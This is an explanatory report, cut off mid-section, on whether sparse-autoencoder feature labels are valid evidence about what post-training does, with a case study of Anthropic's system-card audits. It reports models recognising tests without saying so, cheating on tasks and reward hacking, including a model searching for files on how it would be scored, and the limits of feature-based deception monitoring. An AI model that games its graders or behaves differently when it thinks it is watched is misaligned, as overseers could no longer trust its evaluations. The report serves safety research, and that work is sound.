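# Construct validity of feature labels as evidence about training outcomes

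## How features get their labels and how labels become evidence about training

A feature label is a short description, such as "deception" or "harmful request", of what one small piece of a language model's internal activity seems to represent. A second language model usually writes it. Researchers and AI companies now use these labels to describe what training does. They report that a feature with a certain label grew stronger or weaker during training and conclude that the model became more honest, more cautious or more aware of being tested. Whether the label supports that conclusion is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well the evidence supports the claim that a measure captures the intended concept.

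### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. Most current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running list per token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it.

Such a list is hard to interpret one neuron at a time, because few neurons (single units inside a layer) have one clear meaning. A neuron would have a clear meaning if, for example, it responded whenever the text mentioned something blue and at no other time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) examined 50 random neurons of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by hand and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation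 is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to encode than dimensions, so it gives each concept a direction that runs across many neurons, and each neuron helps encode many concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still treats this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can appear even in networks with enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

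If concepts lie along directions, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on a large stock of recorded activations. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a strength for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature either fires with some positive strength or stays at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant $\mathbf{c}$:

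$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left-hand term penalises a poor copy of the activation. The right-hand term penalises features for firing, which pushes the network to describe each activation with few features. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Templeton and colleagues used this version; other versions enforce sparsity differently.

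As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose the activation is $\mathbf{x} = (3,\ 4.5)$, the dictionary has three features, and $\mathbf{c}$ is zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Bias | Weighted sum plus bias | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3.0, 4.0) |

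The contributions add up to (3.0, 4.4), which is close but not equal to the original activation. Feature C contributes most of the total and feature A contributes nothing. The second number of the activation mixes B and C, which makes it a simple example of a polysemantic neuron.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a given token. For 82% of the features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so most of these features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. The dictionaries' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was therefore left out, and a change during training that falls in that remainder will not show up in any feature. About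 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

The literature uses "feature" in two ways. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally matters to it. On that definition, researchers must show that a structure meets both conditions for deception before they can call it a deception feature. Papers on labelling mostly use the word in a weaker sense, to mean one entry in the dictionary that an SAE has learned, which is the relevant sense for judging a label. Training assigns each entry a number, and the label has to be added afterwards.

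### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can read through millions of features by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 texts on which a neuron responded strongly, had it write an explanation, and then scored the explanation by how well it let GPT-4 predict the neuron's responses. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that only a little over 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A follow-up, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the explanations with the most confident scores.

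SAE features are easier to describe than neurons. In a May 2024 report (a paper version followed in 2026), Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict their activity on new text. On average, the predictions were clearly more accurate for the features. Most labels now in use describe SAE features.

The procedure has changed little since. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set it out in enough detail to follow:

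1. Run the model and its SAE over a large body of general text, in their case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, pick a set of excerpts in which it fires. They used 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each.
3. Mark the tokens on which the feature fired, add the strengths, and ask a language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of what the excerpts have in common.
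4. Store the answer as the feature's label.

One feature fired on phrases like "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label described words for directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal. The labelling procedure costs about $200 per million features and gives the labelling model 1,280 of the 10 million tokens for each feature.

Many labels end up in Neuronpedia, a public directory of features that, according to the site, holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. An entry shows the label and the method and model used to produce it. For example, one feature of the small model Pythia-70M has a label about occurrences of the word "labeled". According to its entry, a bot prompted GPT-4o-mini to write that label. Quite possibly no person had looked at the feature before the label was published. In *np_max-act*, one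 of Neuronpedia's own labelling methods, the labelling model receives only the 24 tokens around each point where the feature fires most strongly.

A label is a hypothesis based on a small sample, usually weighted towards the feature's strongest activations. It may well be right, but it can be wrong in several known ways, which matter more for some uses than for others.

A feature's label depends on which excerpts are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest firings tend to be crisp and accurate for those excerpts but miss the rest of what the feature does. Sampling evenly across weak and strong firings can produce a label too broad to mean much. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that when a feature fires for more than one reason, the label depends on which reason appears among the top examples. Even a well-behaved feature becomes less specific when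 it fires weakly. The strongest firings of Templeton and colleagues' best-known feature were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while the weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about this because strong firings have the most influence on what the model does. Their reasoning is fair for questions about what the feature does at full strength, but it applies less well when someone counts every firing, however faint, and compares the totals.

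A feature's label also depends on the labelling method. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, acknowledges that automated labelling often fails to label a feature accurately. In one case, from a close relative of the SAE, the older method described a feature as a mix of locations, political words and code, while a newer method, which also looks at the words the feature makes more likely as output, labelled it "cities". Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that labels are highly sensitive to the prompt and to the choice of labelling model. In their illustration, three excerpts about someone's strongest childhood memories, a deep appreciation for science and the most rewarding part of a career are labelled "Personal experiences or opinions". That label fits, but so would "warm feelings"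 or "superlatives", and the three excerpts give no basis for choosing between them.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a more worrying result from a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators read the sentences that scored highest along a given direction in the model's activation space and judged whether they shared a pattern. They found one in 80% of cases when the direction was one of the model's own coordinates, and in 82% when it was random. They found one in only 14% of cases when the sentences themselves were picked at random, so they were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. Sentences that lie close together in activation space do have things in common, whichever direction is used to select them. BERT's coordinates are not SAE features, so the result may not fully apply to those features. Still, it means that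 a convincing description of the top examples is weak evidence that the model uses the direction in any special way.

### Post-training and model diffing

The training that feature labels are meant to tell us about happens in stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token and may continue a question instead of answering it. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape the model's behaviour, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers and a record of which one people preferred, often through a second model trained to predict those preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that this second model can be misled, including by flattery. In reinforcement learning with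 verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks and a program checks the results, for example by testing whether code passes its tests. Developers combine these methods in different ways. The third stage for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, uses both program-checked rewards and scores from a language-model judge, over roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists open models with a checkpoint after each stage, including OLMo 2 7B, which has preference optimisation before reinforcement learning, and Apertus 1.5 8B, which has it after. The claim that "post-training changed X" therefore covers several different procedures, and outsiders can separate their effects only where a developer has released the intermediate checkpoints.

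Model diffing means comparing checkpoints to find out how they differ internally. In a simple form described by Barez and colleagues, researchers train an SAE on the base model, keep its features fixed, run both checkpoints over the same prompts and compare how strongly each feature activates. (The main alternative is a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once.) Researchers then rank the features by the size of the change and read the labels at the top of the list. When a dictionary has a million features, researchers often look at a feature's label before anything else about it, and sometimes they look only at the label.

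Some model diffing methods don't examine the internals of the models they compare. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests a procedure in which a third model, the reader, processes the written responses of models A and B. An SAE on the reader supplies the features. The procedure counts how often each feature is above zero on A's responses and on B's, selects the features with the largest gap, and has another language model relabel them and summarize them as hypotheses. The selected features show differences in what the two models write, but they don't measure either model's internal state. According to Barez and colleagues, a language model that compares the responses without an SAE does as well in many respects.

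### The inference from label to training outcome

A construct is the concept that a measure is meant to capture. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) explains that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test that produced it. Suppose a class takes an arithmetic test in autumn without calculators and a similar one in spring with them, and the average rises by twenty marks. Even with fair marking, the rise is poor evidence that the children got better at arithmetic, because the spring score partly measures the calculator. The same scores do support the conclusion that children with calculators get more sums right. Language-model research has already met this problem in its benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles, points out that a high score on a test of "intelligence" may be irrelevant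 or misleading if the test has low construct validity.

When a feature labelled X fires more after training, people may infer that training changed X. For example, if a feature labelled "deception" fires in 2 of every 100 responses before post-training and in 6 of every 100 after it, someone might conclude that post-training made the model more deceptive. Modern validity theory, as Peh and colleagues describe it, treats such an argument as a chain of inferences whose assumptions each need evidence, and the chain in this argument has six links.

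| What has to be true | Where the check comes |
|---|---|
| The label fits the feature | "Measuring how well a label fits its feature" and "Checking for mixed meanings and unstable dictionaries" |
| The feature tracks the concept in the conclusion | "Saying what an honesty or harmfulness feature would have to do" |
| The fit holds on the data used for the comparison | "Testing the label on the data where the claim is made" |
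| The same reading means the same thing in both checkpoints | "Checking that both checkpoints are measured alike" |
| Training caused the difference | "Deciding whether training caused the difference" |
| The difference matters for behaviour | "Testing the label with interventions and independent measures" |

The conclusion depends on every link in the chain. If each link had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 53% of the time. The links are probably not independent, so this figure only illustrates how quickly modest doubts add up. Even if a link fails, the model may still have become more deceptive, but the feature would not be the reason to think so.

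A label might be wrong in two ways. A feature labeled "deception" may also fire on bluffing in card games, or it may miss most deception. The second failure is harder to detect. Templeton and colleagues had a usable way to rate whether text that activated a feature matched its description, but they had more difficulty testing whether the feature fires reliably on matching text, because it is hard to produce text about a concept without bias.

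Even if the label fits perfectly, and the feature fires on all and only the text that concerns deception, this does not show whether the model deceives people. Templeton and colleagues warned against this inference when they separated "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". The rise from 2 to 6 could even result from better behavior, because a model that has learned in post-training to warn its users about scams will write more about deception.

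The labelling model read general text, but the comparison probably runs on chat transcripts or logs of a model using tools, so the label is a guess about what the feature does there. Paulo and colleagues' figures show how much a feature's behaviour depends on the text. In a dictionary of 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired in 10 million tokens of one general corpus, but only 1% never fired on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

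Features are hard to compare across checkpoints because training changes the activations used to measure them. Barez and colleagues report that the direction for a concept can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods cannot be used to distinguish a feature that training introduced from an old one that the model now represents differently. A deception feature's activation might therefore rise from 2 to 6 even though deception plays no larger role in the model's computation.

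Even sound measurements of both checkpoints don't show what caused the gap between them. Repeating the same training recipe with a different random seed might give 3 or 8. The later checkpoint may also write longer answers, which give any feature more chances to fire.

The last issue is how features relate to behaviour. Barez and colleagues take the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in its predecessor. This difference does not establish that the new model uses the feature for anything, or that the old model lacked the means to confess. Behaviour may also change when a feature does not. *Represented but misread* finds that post-training changes how models read out what they represent, so a model may act on a feature quite differently even though the feature is as strong as before.

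## A real case: what Anthropic inferred from labelled features in its system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains a detailed public example of inferring training outcomes from feature labels. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. This one includes a pre-release audit of the model's internals, which Anthropic believed to be the first for a leading language model. In one part of the audit, researchers used labelled features to compare two checkpoints and drew conclusions about evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), alignment and deception.

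Anthropic ran the audit because behavioural tests might make the model look safer than it is elsewhere. As training went on, the model remarked more often during these tests that the situation looked like a test, and models that make such remarks rarely go on to misbehave. Discarding the runs with such remarks would not solve the problem if the model could also recognise a test without saying so.

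### How the comparison worked

Anthropic trained one SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint from partway through post-training. It checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across checkpoints, then used it to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. The comparison doesn't cover anything the model learned before the early checkpoint, either in pretraining or in the first steps after it.

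The researchers used eight sets of text. Four test for misaligned behaviour: one each on blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes, and one of "synthetic honeypots", generated scenarios in which the model has an opportunity to do something wrong while working as an agent. A fifth set tests for sycophancy, and a sixth contains questions about the model's opinions of itself, humans and society. The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, serve mainly as controls.

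For each dataset, the researchers averaged each feature's strength over the tokens and ranked the features by how much the average had changed. In symbols, the change for feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \overline{f_i}^{\,\text{final}} - \overline{f_i}^{\,\text{early}}$$

where the bar stands for the average over tokens. This average favours features that fire often. Suppose a scenario has 1,000 tokens. A feature that gains 2 units of strength on each of 200 punctuation marks gains 0.4 on average. A feature that gains 20 units on the one token where the model decides to lie gains 0.02, and it will rank far lower.

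A language model wrote most of the labels. For some features of interest, people replaced the automatic label with their own, and the published lists mark these labels with an asterisk. The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at texts that activate it and at the output words its direction makes more likely.

For the honeypots, Anthropic measured the features on the prompts alone, so both checkpoints processed the same text. For the other three misalignment tests, it also included the model's responses, so a final model that writes "this looks like a test" may activate test-related features simply because those words are in the text. The honeypot result avoids this problem, but the honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training, so some features may have changed because the model had become familiar with the format.

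### What rose

The published lists give the ten features that rose most on each of six datasets. This table shows where some of them ranked on the four misalignment tests. A dash means the label is not in the top ten.

| Feature label | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content* | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text* | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
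| Sexual/NSFW roleplay* | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Colons after JSON field names in schemas | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Rationalism and AI safety* | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Word fragments and partial tokens | 3 | – | 5 | – |
| Harmful "how to" instruction requests | 5 | – | – | 2 |
| Fictional content and entities* | – | 7 | – | – |

Anthropic singled out four of these as signs of evaluation awareness: fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text, fictional content, and rationalism and AI safety. Rationalism here means the online movement around sites such as LessWrong, where people often discuss AI safety. "Fake or suspicious content" is the only label in all four lists, which is a fair reason to notice it.

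But the feature for colons in JSON, a common format for structured data, appears in three lists, as many as "machine-generated text". Nobody would conclude that post-training gave the model a deeper concern with colons. On the honeypots, this feature rose on identical text, so a feature can evidently climb the ranking without any change that matters for safety. What separates the four chosen features from the colons is the meaning of their labels, and the conclusion therefore depends heavily on those labels. (How often a list this long will contain an interesting label by chance is a matter for "Deciding whether training caused the difference".)

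Of the 60 entries across the six lists, 13 have an asterisk, which means a person wrote the label. These 13 entries belong to five features: the four that Anthropic took as signs of evaluation awareness, and "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". People may well write better labels than the automatic pipeline, but someone who already suspects evaluation awareness may lean towards a label that suggests it. Readers could better judge whether this happened if the lists also gave the automatic labels that were replaced, or if the new labels came from people who didn't know which features had risen.

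Anthropic found minimal change on one control, pretraining documents, which is some reassurance that the features had not drifted everywhere. On the other control, generic chat questions, it found large changes, but mostly in features for conversation formatting, such as the colon after "Human:". None of the four chosen features is in the top ten for chat questions, so their rise was not equally prominent on all text. Chat questions are a weak comparison for honeypots, though, because honeypots are long prompts with emails and tool instructions. A better control would be equally long agent tasks with no temptation, ideally taken from real use.

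### Evaluation awareness

Anthropic's main conclusion was that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios as artificial became more salient during post-training. It did not conclude that the model became better at recognising tests, an ability the model may already have had near the start of post-training. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it was not especially good at recognising evaluations when asked.

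None of the four labels mentions testing, so the conclusion depends on a feature for fake content tracking the model's recognition of a test. But the "fake or suspicious content" feature could plausibly be responding to fraud within the story rather than to the story being invented. The honeypot scenarios are full of misconduct, such as falsified records and incriminating files that the model could delete. The feature fires on false statements and made-up terms, and it makes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. If it is responding to fraud, a model that had become more alert to fraud would show the same rise, which would be good news about its behaviour outside tests.

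A machine did generate the honeypots, so the "machine-generated text" feature may simply be detecting that, without the model inferring that it is being tested. The feature could also activate in ordinary use, where an agent reads a lot of boilerplate and automated email.

The conclusion also depends on each feature having the same meaning in both checkpoints. Stable reconstruction error and sparsity show that the SAE reconstructs both checkpoints' activations about equally well with a similar number of active features, but a feature's meaning could still differ between them.

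Anthropic had other evidence, some of which didn't depend on labels at all. One method was logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the differences between two models' outputs. Logits are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The method samples text from modified scores:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{target}} - \text{logits}_{\text{previous}})$$

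With $\alpha = 0$ this is the target model, and with $\alpha = -1$ it is the previous one. With $\alpha = 1$ it moves past the target by the difference between the two. Suppose a response can continue in only two ways, one of which describes the scenario as a test. If the previous model produces that continuation 2% of the time and the target produces it 10% of the time, the amplified model produces it about 38% of the time.

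On the honeypots, the final Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to call the scenario a test than its earlier checkpoints or the older Claude Sonnet 4 were. Amplification raised the rate further and often made the model say so earlier. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 didn't identify the scenario as a test, but the amplified model said the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic took such cases as a hint that the model may represent a test as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. These results and the steering experiments, discussed in "Testing the label with interventions and independent measures", make evaluation awareness the best supported of the conclusions. Much of the support comes from evidence other than the ranked labels, which the researchers used mainly to decide what to investigate.

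### Sycophancy and misaligned personas

On the sycophancy test, several features for factual explanation rose, including "explanatory and descriptive technical language", which was first in the list, and "encyclopedic and factual informational content", which was fourth. Anthropic noted that this fits its behavioural tests, in which the model had become less sycophantic, and suggested that the model may have learned to explain facts instead of agreeing with the user.

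Most of the evidence in this argument comes from the behavioural tests. The second feature in the same list is "helpful, accommodating assistant responses", and without the behavioural result, someone could cite that label as evidence that the model had become more sycophantic. It is also unclear how much evidence the features add. If the researchers measured them on the model's responses as well as the prompts, a rise in factual-explanation features may only mean that the model now writes more factual explanations, which anyone could see by reading the responses.

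Anthropic also ranked the features that fell most. Two notable ones on the honeypot tests were a feature for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.) Anthropic considered the decreases "suggestive of a genuine increase in the model's alignment", reasoning that training may have inhibited alternative, misaligned personas.

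This conclusion depends more than the others on the last link in the chain, from feature to behaviour. The labels describe kinds of text, but the argument also requires that the features help to produce misaligned behaviour, so that weakening them makes such behaviour less likely. A feature that fires on jailbreaks might instead help the model to notice them, in which case weakening it would be a bad sign. The label is consistent with both possibilities. The final model did behave better on these tests than the earlier checkpoint, but that doesn't show that the two features contributed to the improvement.

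The results on the opinion questions are similarly ambiguous. The feature that fell most represents AI self-reflection, and Anthropic suggested that post-training may have made the model less inclined to give reflective answers about itself. Reading the two checkpoints' answers side by side would test this more directly.

### The missing deception features

Anthropic also reported that its analysis "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features", and listed this absence among its reasons for thinking that the model does not engage in sophisticated strategic deception. However, it called the experiments "far from airtight" and acknowledged that they could not conclusively rule deception out.

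Finding no sign of a change is strong evidence against it only if the method would probably have detected it. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that training made the model more deceptive, and the analysis never raises a false alarm. If it would detect a real increase 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.6%. With a detection rate of 30%, the chance falls only to about 7%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for the Sonnet 4.5 analysis, and there are several reasons to think it could be low.

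To detect deception, the dictionary would need a feature that fires when the model itself deceives, which is a question of recall. The dictionary covers only one layer, and the model might represent deception more clearly at another. Averaging over tokens would dilute the signal from a feature that fires strongly at a few decisive moments. The honeypot measurements could hardly reveal deception by the model, because they leave out everything the model wrote. Ranking by change also misses features that were strong in both checkpoints, so a model that was equally deceptive at the start and end would produce no deception feature in the list.

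The absence of deception-related features also depends on how people label features. The top feature on two of the four tests makes the word "fraud" more likely. If it had been labelled "fraud and deception", a deception-related feature would have topped the list, and the report would have described the same data differently. The texts that activate the feature may well justify its current label, but a claim that no feature of some kind appeared can be no more reliable than the labels of the features that did appear.

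### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a similar comparison and was more cautious about some of the results. The researchers inspected the top ten features by hand and published some of their labels and ranks. "Narrative storytelling prose" ranked second on both the blackmail test and a test about framing someone for crimes, and eighth on research sabotage. On these tests, activation fell for several features related to harmful content and for one related to refusing harmful or manipulative instructions. Anthropic said the significance of these trends was unclear, and suggested that the model might increasingly be treating the scenarios as low-stakes stories or roleplay.

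In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a rise in a fictional-content feature counted as evidence of evaluation awareness. For Opus 4.5, a rise in a storytelling feature was judged to have no clear meaning, although seeing a scenario as a story is close to seeing it as a test. The behavioural evidence also differed. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 did: in 12.7% of cases versus 26.5% without reasoning, and 17.1% versus 36.3% with it. When asked directly, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use. These figures compare two models rather than two checkpoints of one model, so they don't contradict the feature result, but they do show how much the interpretation of a label can depend on other evidence.

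Anthropic also followed a hand-picked set of features through part of the reinforcement learning, and saw no substantial increase in features for deception or evaluation awareness. This is better evidence than their absence from a top-ten list, because the researchers had chosen the features in advance and looked at them directly. It still depends on the features matching their labels, and some matched poorly. A "fraud/deception" feature fired on roleplay. Another feature, which rose substantially early in post-training, fired on tool calls, formatting, seemingly random image tokens and some of the tokens in a sentence in which Claude introduces itself. It also makes the words "loyal" and "faithful" more likely, and a label based on those words could make the rise look like evidence that training had made the model more loyal.

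In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, the model diffing takes up about two pages. The researchers again inspected by hand the features that rose or fell most between several checkpoints, and described the "more notable and interpretable" ones, this time without ranks. They reported four patterns:

- Features for AIs in science fiction and for AIs explaining their own nature fell on the agentic misalignment prompts. Anthropic suggested that the model may associate these scenarios less strongly with science fiction.
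- Features for uncertainty, misinformation and factual accuracy rose on training tasks and tests that check whether the model is honest when it doesn't know an answer.
- Features for scepticism about supernatural claims rose on sycophancy transcripts, in which users often make unsupported claims.
- A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content rose across a broad range of tests.

Anthropic judged many of the changes consistent with the improvements it had intended and saw no particularly concerning patterns. But "consistent with" is a weak standard when the same people choose which features to describe and already know what the training was for. If the uncertainty features had fallen, someone could have called that consistent with improved knowledge and less guessing. A stronger test would be to predict, before the comparison, which features should rise, on which data and by how much.

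The spiritual feature is the hardest to explain as an intended improvement, and Anthropic offered no interpretation of it. In the behavioural audit, Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on spiritual behaviour, such as unprompted prayer or proclamations about the cosmos. Someone who had only the feature label might have expected Opus 4.6 to score higher. The two results can both be true, because the audit compared two models and the feature result compared checkpoints of one.

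The Opus 4.6 tests also show why a small change in evaluation awareness between checkpoints does not mean that its level is low. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each response to the blackmail test. It counted a response as test-aware if any of the descriptions suggested awareness of being tested. By this generous criterion, the rate of unspoken evaluation awareness was very high. Model diffing had produced no concerning findings about evaluation awareness in the same model. The two results are compatible because diffing detects what changed between checkpoints, and the awareness may have been present throughout.

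### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview started instead with a change in behaviour and then looked for features that could explain it. The researchers collected transcripts in which a post-trained version of the model had done something misaligned, and cut each one off just before the action. They then had both the pretrained base model and the final model continue from that point, and graded whether the same kind of behaviour appeared.

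Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased most with post-training. Deception or concealment decreased modestly, as did destructive actions. Because the transcripts came from cases where a post-trained model had misbehaved, the comparison is probably biased towards finding increases, which makes the decreases somewhat more convincing. Anthropic also cautioned that the text before the cut may already contain subtle misalignment that the base model then continues, and that a base model's natural behaviour in a long coding session is hard to define.

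The researchers then tried to trace these changes to particular features, with little success. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, so a change in its activation could not by itself explain a change in the model's behaviour. They also found no clear correlation between how strongly steering a feature affected behaviour and how much its activation had shifted.

This result matters to anyone who reads a ranked list of features, because the usual inference assumes that a feature has roughly the same effect at both checkpoints. The features associated with rule-breaking made the inference even harder, since they encouraged rule-breaking in some contexts and discouraged it in others. Anthropic published no figures for the lack of correlation, and the result comes from one model and one family of behaviours, so it doesn't show that activation changes are never informative.

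A much simpler method worked better in some cases. The researchers searched the training data for key phrases and commands from the unwanted behaviour, and found data that had specifically reinforced it. They concluded that such data may explain at least some of the changes better than any general internal mechanism does.

### Company practice in 2026

Anthropic also used labelled features on a larger scale to monitor Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning as it ran. An automated pipeline picked out features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), evaluation awareness and distress. The researchers flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation in it was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where a feature had fired for an uninteresting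 reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most concerning groups.

The filtering is essential because, with 20 unrelated features and a 1% threshold for each, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. But the method relies much less on accurate labels than model diffing does, because a label only has to lead a reviewer to a transcript worth reading. In one flagged case, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the filesystem for files about how its task would be scored. Reviewers could see this search in the transcript, whether or not "strategic manipulation" was a good name for the feature. In another case, a feature for guilt and shame fired as the model emptied files that it had no tool to delete. The missing tool turned out to be a bug in the training task.

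The card for Claude Opus 4.7 uses the same monitoring procedure. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, interpretability tools found hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader. The model almost never put this awareness into words. The figure measures how common the awareness was during training, but doesn't show whether training increased it. At the end of June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

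Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, presents its analyses of model internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". They take up about four pages, compared with 26 in the Sonnet 4.5 card, and there is no separate section on model diffing.

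## Saying what an honesty or harmfulness feature would have to do

Anthropic interpreted a fictional-content feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 differently from a storytelling feature in Claude Opus 4.5. These interpretations would be easier to judge if the researchers had said beforehand how they defined the construct and what a feature that measures it should do. Psychologists developed much of the theory for this in the 1950s, for tests of traits such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly.

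### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety. The test might measure academic ambition, for example, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

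To choose between these explanations, researchers work out what else each one predicts. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a person is, with how badly the person thinks under electric shocks, and with scores on an existing anxiety questionnaire. In the example they do, at 0.45, 0.55 and 0.68 respectively. If the test measured ambition, its scores should correlate with social class and career aims, but they don't. Cronbach and Meehl call the full set of expected relations a nomological network. Some of the relations can link one construct to another, but at least some must involve something observable.

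For a feature labelled "deception", a network might include these predictions:

- The feature fires when the model tells a user something that the model has good evidence is false.
- It stays quiet when the model answers the same question truthfully.
- It fires more often when the model has more to gain from lying.
- Its strength has little to do with the length, politeness or topic of the response.

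When a feature fires on the texts used to write its label, that doesn't count as a successful prediction. *Case Study*, a web page that applies construct validity to SAE features, calls that evidence circular because someone wrote the label to fit those texts.

The network has to come first because people use the same word for different things. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others, while another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) likewise recommends building the network before the test when testing language models, because a test built without one may leave out important parts of the construct.

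Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, which is a fairly close analogy to post-training. If coaching raises a pupil's intelligence test score and also improves their schoolwork, the test probably measures intellectual functioning, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure. Similarly, if a "deception" feature weakens during post-training but the model still lies as often, that is evidence against the label, and nobody should report the weaker feature as a gain in honesty.

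Psychologists often skip this work themselves. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Agreement with other measures

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement with measures of other traits, so a test can fail because it correlates too highly with them.

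One of their examples is about honesty. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on several traits and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The table gives the correlations with peer-rated honesty.

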